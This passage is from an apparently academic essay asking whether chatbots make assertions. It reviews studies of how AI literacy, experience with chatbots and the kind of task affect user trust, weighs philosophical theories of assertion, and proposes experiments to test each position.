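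AI literacy need not have the same effect on whether users take a chatbot's statements as claims by the company that runs it. Someone can understand how Air Canada's chatbot works and still hold the airline to what the chatbot says. Literacy also need not reduce belief. A user who knows which questions a model answers well may check those answers less. She could therefore be less likely than other users to take answers as claims but more likely to believe them, and a trust rating would show only the difference in belief.

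Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Most people they polled expected the opposite. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, saw a report that ChatGPT had written, and said how much they would use such a program for four writing assignments. Willingness was about half a point higher on a five-point scale for every ten more questions a student got wrong.

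In a separate 1,000-person study, people with lower AI literacy scores found AI more magical and felt more awe, but also feared it more and rated it less capable. Their greater interest in AI therefore didn't come from a higher opinion of what it can do. Willingness to use AI is also a poor guide to how people take its answers, since a student can ask a chatbot for a love poem without taking any line as a claim.

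Tully and colleagues explain their finding by suggesting that people who know little about AI think it must have human qualities, such as a sense of humor, to do what it does, while people who know more realize that it doesn't need them. If so, users who know less about AI should also be more inclined to attribute beliefs to a chatbot and to take its answers as sincere. But the main studies measured agreement with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and a person can agree with that without thinking that a chatbot means what it says.

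Their last study supports part of this explanation. Each of 1,006 participants received one of two lists of ten tasks and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would prefer a human or an AI to make the key decision. One list had tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other had tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. Participants who got five more questions right on a 17-question AI literacy test rated AI 0.6 points less favorably on the first list but 0.4 points more favorably on the second. More AI-literate people thus seem readier to use AI for factual work, which is consistent with seeing it either as an instrument or as a well-informed speaker.

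Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew instead of teaching them, so some other difference between the groups may explain the results. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' research comes closest to a randomized lesson. It made viewers warier of an AI that contradicted itself but hardly changed how much knowledge they attributed to language models. A better test would randomly assign some people to a proper course on language models, then ask everyone whether a chatbot's wrong answer was a false claim or only false text.

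### A chatbot that answers questions about radiation

*When chatbots talk about risks* (Geiger, Reining and Wachenfeld-Schell, 2026) seems at first to contradict Tully and colleagues. The study surveyed 3,000 internet users in April 2025 for Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection, which plans to introduce a chatbot for emergencies. Participants read about either an accident at a nuclear power plant near the border or a lost capsule of radioactive material. They then watched a video in which a fictional person affected by the event questioned the office's chatbot.

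The researchers combined five ratings into a trust score: whether participants found the chatbot's information credible, trusted its answers, and would follow its advice, pass its information on and use it again.

| Group | Share with high trust in the chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Good knowledge of AI | 57% |
| Little knowledge of AI | 42% |
| Uses chatbots daily or several times a week | 56% |
| Uses chatbots about once a week | 53% |
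| Uses chatbots less often or never | 42% |
| High trust in information from government institutions | 59% |
| Medium trust in it | 36% |
| Low trust in it | 27% |

The German participants who rated their own knowledge of AI higher trusted the chatbot more, but Tully and colleagues mostly measured knowledge with tests. Self-ratings and test scores can differ a lot, since confident people may rate their knowledge highly whatever they know. The task may also matter. Giving official safety information is closer to the fact-checking tasks, for which Tully and colleagues also found that more AI-literate people were more favorable to AI.

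Participants who knew little about AI or little about radioactivity were more likely to choose the middle of the scale, so the 42% figure doesn't mean that the rest distrusted the chatbot. Someone who can't judge an answer about radiation may neither believe nor disbelieve it, and that indecision is compatible with every reading.

Participants with good knowledge of AI were also more likely to recognize that the chatbot was not human. This suggests that people can trust a chatbot's answers while knowing that no person is writing them. But the same participants found the chatbot easier to use, more likeable and more empathetic, so they may have had a better opinion of chatbots in general.

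The widest gap in the table, from 27% to 59%, is between people with low and high trust in government information. This fits the company version of the claim reading, with the radiation office as the company, because people who distrust the authorities should also distrust the chatbot's answers if those are the office's own statements. However, people who distrust an office may also expect it to build a bad instrument, and some participants may be trusting in general. Geiger and colleagues could have separated these explanations by attributing the same chatbot to the office for some participants and to a software company for others.

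When asked what matters in a chatbot, 92% said truthful information, 36% said empathy and 33% said it should be human. Geiger and colleagues call this instrumental trust. But people would probably also put truth ahead of warmth in a human spokesperson during a nuclear accident, so these preferences don't show that respondents see a chatbot as an instrument.

The researchers made eight versions of the video, varying the chatbot's name, tone, form of address and use of emojis. Participants found the warmer, more informal versions more human, but their trust in the answers was similar across versions. Chen and colleagues' companion video also didn't change agreement, though the stakes in both studies were imaginary.

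### Amount of use

In the German survey, regular chatbot users trusted the radiation chatbot more than other people did. Like the surveys on use and attributed consciousness, this one can't show whether using chatbots changes people's attitudes. An experiment that controls what experience people have can test this.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot over five conversations and answered those again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

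With feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded people 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and the always-right chatbot had no reliable advantage. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and became warier only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. This suggests that people do not learn how accurate a chatbot is just by using it, at least within five conversations.

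The drop to 21% has more than one possible explanation. Participants may have rejected the adviser's answers because they thought it was lying to them. Or they may have learned to choose the opposite of what it said, which works when an adviser is always wrong and there are only two options.

In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with a bare statement of the answer the assistant said was correct. A good record did not increase persuasion significantly more in conversations than with bare statements. They suggest that participants may simply have learned how reliable a cue was, which is how people come to rely on an instrument. The conversations were more persuasive overall, but arguments can persuade people who trust neither the speaker nor the device.

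Another experiment compared chatbots with other participants acting as advisers. People followed the chatbots' advice 83% of the time and the human advisers' 65%, and a good record helped the chatbots more than the humans. Perhaps people expect a chatbot that has been right to stay right, but think a person who knows physics may be bad at probability. But the human advisers probably also gave weaker arguments, and at least one used mistaken reasoning to persuade someone of the right answer.

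### Kind of task

A user may take different parts of the same conversation in different ways. If she asks a factual question, the reply can be a claim. Advice such as "talk to your doctor first" is a recommendation, though it usually depends on claims about the risks. A draft email is text for her to send under her own name, so if it contains a falsehood, she makes the claim when she sends it. Code is a set of instructions for a machine, but a note saying that the code sorts a list by date can be true or false.

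Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people reported critical thinking across tasks in which they created something, sought information or asked for advice. But the analysis also controlled for confidence in the AI, which could hide an effect of the task. If people are more critical of advice because they have less confidence in the AI as an adviser, that difference would appear as an effect of confidence instead of the task.

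The same amount of critical thinking can also take different forms. One participant ran code that Claude had written to see whether it worked, and another rewrote a paper's abstract because ChatGPT's tone was too emphatic for science. Neither was deciding whether to believe what the chatbot said, which may partly explain why users in Anthropic's logs fact-check less when Claude is producing a document or code.

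Trust also varies with the subject of the question. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, asking each person to rate two randomly chosen topics out of six. Between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, but only 38% did on personal relationships. Because the topics were assigned at random, the gap is unlikely to come from different kinds of people rating different topics.

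Users may discount a chatbot's answers about relationships because it does not know the people involved, or because such questions often have no accurate answer. In either case, they could still take the answers as sincere claims. A woman who asks whether to forgive her brother could discount the reply because she sees it as generated text, or because she sees it as the opinion of a speaker who has never met him.

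### Why trust can grow without a change of reading

People choose how much they use chatbots, so heavy users may have trusted them from the start. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people trust chatbots and 50 don't, and that 40 of the first group but only 10 of the second go on to use them daily. Then 80% of daily users trust chatbots, compared with 20% of everyone else, although nobody has changed their mind. A gap like the one in the German survey could arise this way.

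A similar problem affects whole samples. In Enock and Margetts' online survey, 93% of participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% for the UK in a 2026 Ipsos survey they cite. Their participants may therefore have been unusually comfortable with the technology, and the trust figures may be too high for the country as a whole.

The factors are also correlated with each other. Young Germans used chatbots more and rated their knowledge of AI more highly, so comparing heavy with light users partly means comparing young people with old. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less reported using it more. Researchers who treat frequent use as a sign of AI literacy could therefore get the direction of the effect of literacy wrong.

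Tasks differ in how quickly users find out that an answer was wrong. Code often fails as soon as someone runs it, whereas bad legal advice may cause no trouble for months. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues adjusted their trust only when they received feedback, so two people who use chatbots equally often could end up with very different levels of trust. A programmer might know fairly well how far to rely on her chatbot, while a tenant who asks about his lease might have no better idea than on his first day.

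Models have also improved between studies, so users who trust them more may have correctly learned that they are more reliable. In the earlier example, a wrong answer wasted 20 minutes and a check took two. Skipping the check would lose three minutes on average at an error rate of 15% but only one at 5%, so checking is worthwhile only at the higher rate. A user can therefore be right to stop checking when a better model lowers the rate from 15% to 5%, even if she has regarded the answers as unverified text throughout.

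To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign who uses a chatbot and for what, keep the model the same for several months, and give some users feedback on its errors. They would also have to ask users directly how they interpret the answers. The table summarizes the evidence for each factor.

| Factor | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | What remains untested |
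| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the subject | People more confident in their own ability report more critical thinking | Moderate for self-reported effort, but confidence only stands in for expertise; none for the reading | Whether experts who spot an error call it a false claim or faulty output |
| Knowledge of language models | Higher test scores go with less willingness to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, and more for other tasks; higher self-rated knowledge goes with more trust | Good for willingness to use AI, though correlational; weak for the reading | Whether teaching people how models work makes them stop taking answers as claims |
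| Amount of use | Regular users report more trust; experience makes trust more accurate only with feedback | Weak for long-term use, because users choose themselves; good for short-term experience with feedback | Whether months of use change the reading when the model stays the same |
| Kind of task | Less trust on relationships than on factual topics; no clear difference in critical thinking between creating, seeking information and asking for advice | Good for stated trust by topic; weak for the reading | Whether the same user takes facts, advice, drafts and code differently |

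## Whether users' views can settle if chatbots assert

Even if researchers ran the missing experiments and found that nearly all users take a chatbot's answers as claims, the chatbot might not be claiming anything, because many people can be wrong about the same thing. But assertion is a social practice, and in some social practices what people accept settles the matter. A banknote, for example, is money because people accept it as money. If assertion works the same way, users could hardly be wrong about whether a chatbot is making claims.

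### The argument from user treatment

In steps, the argument is:

1. Users treat chatbots' outputs as claims.
2. Whether an utterance is an assertion depends on how the people in a practice treat it.
3. Therefore, chatbots' outputs are assertions.

The observations behind the premise about users come from Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026). Petruzella borrows a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an informant, who tells you something, and a mere source, such as a thermometer, that you read. He argues that people treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. They challenge answers, accept retractions as meaningful, expect consistency and get frustrated by evasion. He criticizes people as inconsistent because they engage with what a chatbot tells them about history or law but dismiss whatever it says about its own inner states. He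 doesn't conclude that the outputs are assertions.

Petruzella grants that his evidence is not formal social science. He relies on introspection, on familiar behavior such as arguing with chatbots, and on the fact that companies design them to apologize and correct themselves. But designing a chatbot to be treated as a speaker doesn't show that people treat it as one. People also behave in some of these ways toward instruments. For example, they care whether a thermometer is accurate and act on its readings. Users' reproaches in logged conversations are stronger evidence, but they came from a handful of people.

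The preprint *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated* reports more systematic evidence, on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. "Your pharmacist's new assistant can help" presupposes that the pharmacist has a new assistant, and a listener who didn't know this will usually just accept it. Participants accepted presuppositions in sentences labeled as AI-generated, and believed the sentences even when they thought the source unreliable. Other participants responded in much the same way to an unreliable human. This supports the premise, but readers of a novel also accept that the heroine has a sister as soon as the text mentions her, so accepting a presupposition doesn't require taking anyone to have claimed it. The finding that participants believed the sentences is more relevant, though people also believe labels and gauges.

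One objection is that users only act as if chatbots were informants. Petruzella replies that the practice is either genuine testimony, with all its commitments, or an elaborate pretense, in which case we should ask why we continue it. On Mallory's account of make-believe, people continue because they learn things. Petruzella's two options also leave out the user with the two medicines who types "that's wrong, the leaflet says otherwise" just to get a better output, neither trusting a speaker nor imagining one. And if she takes the answer as the company's claim, that supports at most the conclusion that the company asserted something.

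### Theories on which users can simply be wrong

The premise about practice depends on what assertion is. In his talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, the computational linguist David Schlangen (2025) cites a division of theories into four types. They explain assertion in terms of the speaker's attitudes, the common ground of a conversation, the speaker's commitments, or the rules that constitute the act.

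If assertion requires certain attitudes in the speaker, users can't make a chatbot's output an assertion by treating it as one. On Paul Grice's account, as Williams and Bayne set it out, a pharmacist who tells a customer that two medicines are safe together intends him to believe it, to recognize that intention, and to believe it partly because he recognizes it. The customer can't give her any of these intentions by how he treats her words. Williams and Bayne give the example of ants that happen to spell a sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. Even if a whole village took the sentence as a message, the ants would not have said anything.

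Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't assert because they have neither beliefs nor intentions. If they are right, users who take an answer as the chatbot's own claim are mistaken, however many of them there are. Evidence against the argument would have to come from the models. Williams and Bayne describe research by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne think such states are at least somewhat like beliefs, though other researchers urge caution. A survey of users can't settle the question, because users' views can change while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues, for example, changed how much of a mind people attributed to language models by showing them a short video.

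Users matter more on a common-ground theory. The common ground is roughly what everyone in a conversation takes for granted. If the woman doesn't challenge "you can take them together" and goes on to ask about doses, she is now taking it for granted. But Williams and Bayne point out that, on such theories, the speaker is also expected to keep track of the common ground. Without that requirement, a departures board would be making assertions whenever travelers relied on it to plan.

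Another theory also leaves users' opinions out. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* treats assertion as a particular way of passing on knowledge and looks to its best examples to learn what it is, just as chemists study pure samples of gold even if people also call some alloys "gold". In those examples the speaker is disposed to get things right for the listener, which is a form of respect. Within a joint activity, anyone who respects you in this way deserves the same respect in return. The paper argues that we don't owe current language models such respect, so they can't have it for us and don't assert.

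Users' attitudes have little bearing on that argument. Many people may feel that they owe a chatbot politeness without actually owing it. The argument's weak point is the premise that we owe the models nothing. Anyone who suspects that a model does care about getting things right for its users will therefore reject that premise, and the paper then needs another way to show that the model doesn't care.

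### Commitment and sanctions

Commitment theories best support the premise about practice. Schlangen quotes the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that commitment to a claim is a social status that a community creates by treating people as committed. This sounds like the banknote example, since if everybody treated the chatbot as committed to the safety of the two medicines, it would seem to be committed.

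Schlangen nevertheless denies that chatbots assert. In his view, something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, from annoying somebody to losing status or freedom, and a chatbot has no reason to care about these as a person does. Its output can therefore change a listener's beliefs as an assertion would, but doesn't entitle the listener to rely on anyone's commitment. Suppose a woman tells her husband that some pills are safe, and he doubts it. If a pharmacist told her so, she can refer him to the pharmacist, but if a chatbot did, she has to answer his doubts herself. Similarly, the lawyer Steven Schwartz had to answer to the court for cases that ChatGPT had invented.

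*The Polite Liar* (2025), by contrast, argues that a model makes an assertion when it states that a meeting is at 3 PM without access to a calendar. On this view, the model claims knowledge it lacks and so breaks a norm of assertion. But a model can break a norm only if the norm applies to it. A dog that knocks a bishop onto the wrong square, for example, hasn't made an illegal move in chess. The airport-gate finding doesn't settle whether people apply such a norm to chatbots.

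*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) gives the most developed account of when the norms apply. It sets two requirements for a system to be able to assert. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to tell people how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable. A model that developers have further trained to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may meet it.

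Such a model still fails the requirement about sanctions. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn think that sanctioning a speaker involves three things:

- Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's record, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since people's ratings shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. For that, the chatbot would need interests, so it would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People track its accuracy and it responds to them, but losing credibility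 isn't bad for it, and it doesn't seem to assert anything.

So on this account, how users treat a chatbot matters but can't settle whether it asserts. In experiments, people who were given feedback lowered their trust in a chatbot that kept giving wrong answers, but such experiments can't show that the chatbot is worse off as a result. A user who scolds a chatbot is trying to sanction it, but whether she succeeds depends on whether the chatbot can be made worse off, and the same would be true if she shouted at a printer.

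The company behind a chatbot does have something to lose, so it might be the one asserting. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy assertion, or speaking for somebody else. A person who reads out a script only passes on someone else's words. A spokesperson with some freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer believes, so she must be open to sanction herself. A chatbot that composes its own sentences seems more like the spokesperson but, on their view, is not open to sanction. Williams and Bayne think this leaves no attractive version of proxy assertion for chatbots.

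Yet the Air Canada case shows that a practice can make a company responsible for what its chatbot says. The banknote comparison works fairly well here, but it took a tribunal's ruling, not just a customer's belief, to make the company responsible. Anyone who defends the argument from user treatment has to count judges, employers and companies as part of the practice, and they disagree about whose claim a chatbot's answer is.

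### Answers between yes and no

Williams and Bayne think chatbots are "proto-asserters", meaning they have only some features of assertion or have them only to a degree. They compare chatbots to toddlers. When a parent asks what a toddler did today and the toddler answers "zoo!", she seems to be doing something like asserting. But she only partly grasps the words, and losing credibility wouldn't be bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne don't claim that chatbots are just like toddlers, only that both fall between asserting and not asserting. A recalibrating thermometer has a much weaker claim to being a proto-asserter, since it can't explain or defend its readings or switch from stating to joking.

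Their position conflicts with that of Green and Michel, who doubt that anything can be partly a speech act. User data could show whether ordinary people think of claiming as a matter of degree. Researchers could ask participants how fully a thermometer, a toddler, a chatbot and an adult had each claimed something. They would need to look at individual answers, because an average of 4 on a seven-point scale could mean that everyone chose 4 or that half chose 1 and half chose 7. Only the first pattern would suggest an in-between category. Even then, a participant might choose 4 because she was unsure, so researchers would also need to ask how certain she was. Finding out whether a chatbot has the partial abilities in question would still require research on chatbots.

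Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts from the idea that speaking creates obligations to the listener. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to that friend to be right and to have good reason for what you say. Löhr imagines a digital assistant that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, which is the start time in Hong Kong. The user seems to be owed an apology, but the assistant doesn't seem capable of owing one, and Löhr argues that treating it as a proxy for its owner doesn't solve the problem. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no language for what they do, or we must broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them. He prefers to broaden it.

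This argument includes Löhr's empirical claim that we can't help describing chatbots in terms of assertions and promises. But users can also describe them as devices, as Schwartz did when he compared ChatGPT to a search engine. A more precise test would check whether people think the debt is owed to somebody in particular. Suppose a stranger reads the film time over the user's shoulder and misses the film too. If participants thought that the assistant owed the user a correction but owed the stranger nothing, they would be treating its answer as speech addressed to the user. If they thought that both had the same complaint, or that only the manufacturer owed anything, the gap Löhr describes would be harder to find in ordinary thinking. Even if people believe that a chatbot owes the user something, they could be wrong, because chatbots may be unable to owe anything.

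In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that chatbots satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which explains why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense but not in another. This approach is more permissive than that of Williams and Bayne, who describe a single capacity that chatbots have only partly, because Marsili sees no need to choose one conception. Leighton (2026) holds a related view in *Do LLMs Speak?*, that language models do participate in linguistic practice but fall short of being responsible speakers.

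Pluralism predicts that users' answers depend on how researchers word the question. The same woman might agree that the chatbot presented the pills as safe, deny that it gave her its word, and be unsure whether it told her anything. If participants disagreed less once each question specified the intended sense, that would support Marsili's explanation of the conflicting intuitions. But the dispute over what human speakers "should" say showed that answers also vary with wording when only one concept is involved, so a shift in answers alone wouldn't be enough to support pluralism.

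### Fictionalism as description and as advice

If fictionalism describes what users do, user data could refute it. Mallory intends it at least partly as such a description, since he wants it to fit how people engage with chatbots. If most users believed that a speaker had made them a claim, or treated the answers only as instrument readings, his account would be wrong about them.

Somebody could instead recommend that users treat chatbot statements as make-believe. Schlangen comes close to this. He suggests replacing warnings that ChatGPT makes errors with telling users that they are watching improvised theater, in which an actor plays someone who is talking to them, or that they should trust a chatbot as much as a conversation in a dream. No finding about what users do now could refute this recommendation, just as a survey of smokers can't refute the advice to stop smoking. But a trial could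 show that the advice doesn't help, for example if users who received it believed as many false answers as before.

Defenders of the descriptive version can respond to unfavorable data by saying that make-believe need not be conscious. This response makes their view harder to test, but not impossible. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter would correctly deny playing a game. His theory therefore classifies some people as not pretending, and researchers could count them.

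A bigger difficulty is that he extends make-believe to instruments. In his view, a person who successfully uses a pocket calculator must also be playing a game in which its marks are answers. If using any instrument this way involves pretense, a user who treats a chatbot exactly like a calculator is pretending too, and no experiment could distinguish the pretense reading from the text-to-check reading. Much of the data could then not count against his description, but we would also learn very little about chatbots from it.

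To keep the view testable, a fictionalist could say in advance which expectations only someone playing along would have. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that it read the leaflet yesterday, and later that it has never seen the leaflet. If she takes its answers as claims, she should think it told her something false. If she is playing along, she may object that it has broken character, although she never believed it had read anything. If she treats the output as text to check, she should see the contradiction only as a sign that the system is unreliable. Researchers could record her reaction before asking what she believes, so the test wouldn't depend on her having noticed that she was pretending.

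### Lay judgments as philosophical evidence

All of this assumes that ordinary people's judgments bear on what assertion is, which philosophers dispute. One reason to think these judgments matter is that ordinary people make assertions, challenge them and excuse false ones every day. A theory on which most everyday statements weren't assertions would be a bad one. Kneer and Turri disagree about the norm of assertion, but both test their theories against the judgments of people without philosophical training.

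Whether people say a chatbot asserted something depends on what they believe about chatbots as well as on their concept of assertion. People who called whales fish understood the word "fish" but were wrong about whales. A user who thinks ChatGPT looks up each fact in a database and a user who knows it can answer without doing so could share one concept of assertion and still disagree about whether ChatGPT asserted something. If a large majority of users agreed that "the chatbot claimed it", that would show how people use the word "claimed", given what they believe about chatbots.

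An experiment could separate people's concept of assertion from their opinions about how language models work by telling participants the relevant facts and changing one at a time. Some would read about a system with no beliefs, some about one with beliefs but nothing to lose, and some about one with both beliefs and interests. All would then judge whether the system had claimed that two medicines were safe to take together. If participants said that only the system without beliefs had made no claim, that would be evidence that the ordinary concept of assertion requires belief. The results would bear on the premise about what assertion is, even if the public is wrong about how language models work. However, participants might not fully accept what they had read, and they would again need to judge a thermometer for comparison.

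Philosophers may also use "assertion" as a technical term. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* acknowledges that its use of the word is partly a terminological decision, which no survey could show to be false. Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories are too closely tied to human features and expect a more abstract notion to fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would first have to develop that notion and show that it is better than the existing ones. Evidence that users already apply the ordinary words to chatbots without hesitation might encourage philosophers to try, but it wouldn't supply the notion or show that it is better.

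If people widely treat chatbots as asserting things, the meaning of "assert" could also change. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and "assert" might similarly come to cover what chatbots do. It would then be true that chatbots assert, but this wouldn't show that they had beliefs or anything to lose. Löhr's proposal to broaden the concept of responsibility is a deliberate change of this kind. *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* (2025), a talk, describes two ways of using language, one in which a model's output counts as speech and one in which it doesn't, and holds that neither is more correct. It argues that lawmakers should choose whichever serves society's goals, and recommends that they not count the output as speech. Users' current views would then matter only insofar as they affect the results of a law.

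The banknote example suggests that how people treat a thing can sometimes change more than the word they use for it. If laws and customs attached consequences to a chatbot's false statements, somebody would become answerable for them. Schlangen considers making chatbots legal persons, but points out that responsibility for a legal person ultimately falls on natural persons, such as a chief executive, and that no chief executive seems willing to accept it. Users can also abandon a model that gives bad answers, or its developer can retrain it, but he calls this only a semblance of accountability in aggregate. In both cases people or companies would bear the loss, which supports the view that they assert through the chatbot more than the view that the chatbot itself asserts.

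The table lists findings that would count for or against each position. For some of these positions, findings about users are evidence only about the concept of assertion, and don't settle what chatbots are like.

| Position | Would count for it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argument from user treatment | Users, courts and companies all hold the chatbot itself to its answers, in ways they do not hold an equally accurate database | Users treat the chatbot like the database, or hold only the company to the answers |
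| Assertion requires belief or intention | People stop saying that a system claimed something once they learn that it has no beliefs or intentions | They go on saying so, but do not say it of a thermometer |
| Butlin and Viebahn: chatbots cannot assert because nobody can sanction them | People deny that an accurate, responsive system claimed anything if it has nothing to lose | People see no difference between systems with and without something to lose; or research on models shows that they have interests |
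| Williams and Bayne: chatbots are proto-asserters | Individuals confidently place chatbots between thermometers and adults, and higher as the systems gain abilities | Individuals divide into a firm yes and a firm no |
| Löhr: chatbots' speech creates debts that nobody can properly owe | People think the chatbot itself owes a correction to the person it addressed, and not to a bystander | People describe the error without any such debt, or think that only the company owes anything |
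| Marsili: chatbots assert in some senses and not in others | The same person gives different answers for different senses, and disagreement shrinks once the sense is clear | People give the same answer, and disagree as much, whatever the sense |
| Fictionalism as a description | Users expect the chatbot to stay in character but do not believe what it says about itself | Users believe that a speaker told them something, or have no expectations beyond those they have of an instrument |
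| Fictionalism as advice | Users who receive the advice believe fewer false answers and still learn from true ones | The advice changes nothing, or makes users reject true answers as often as false ones |
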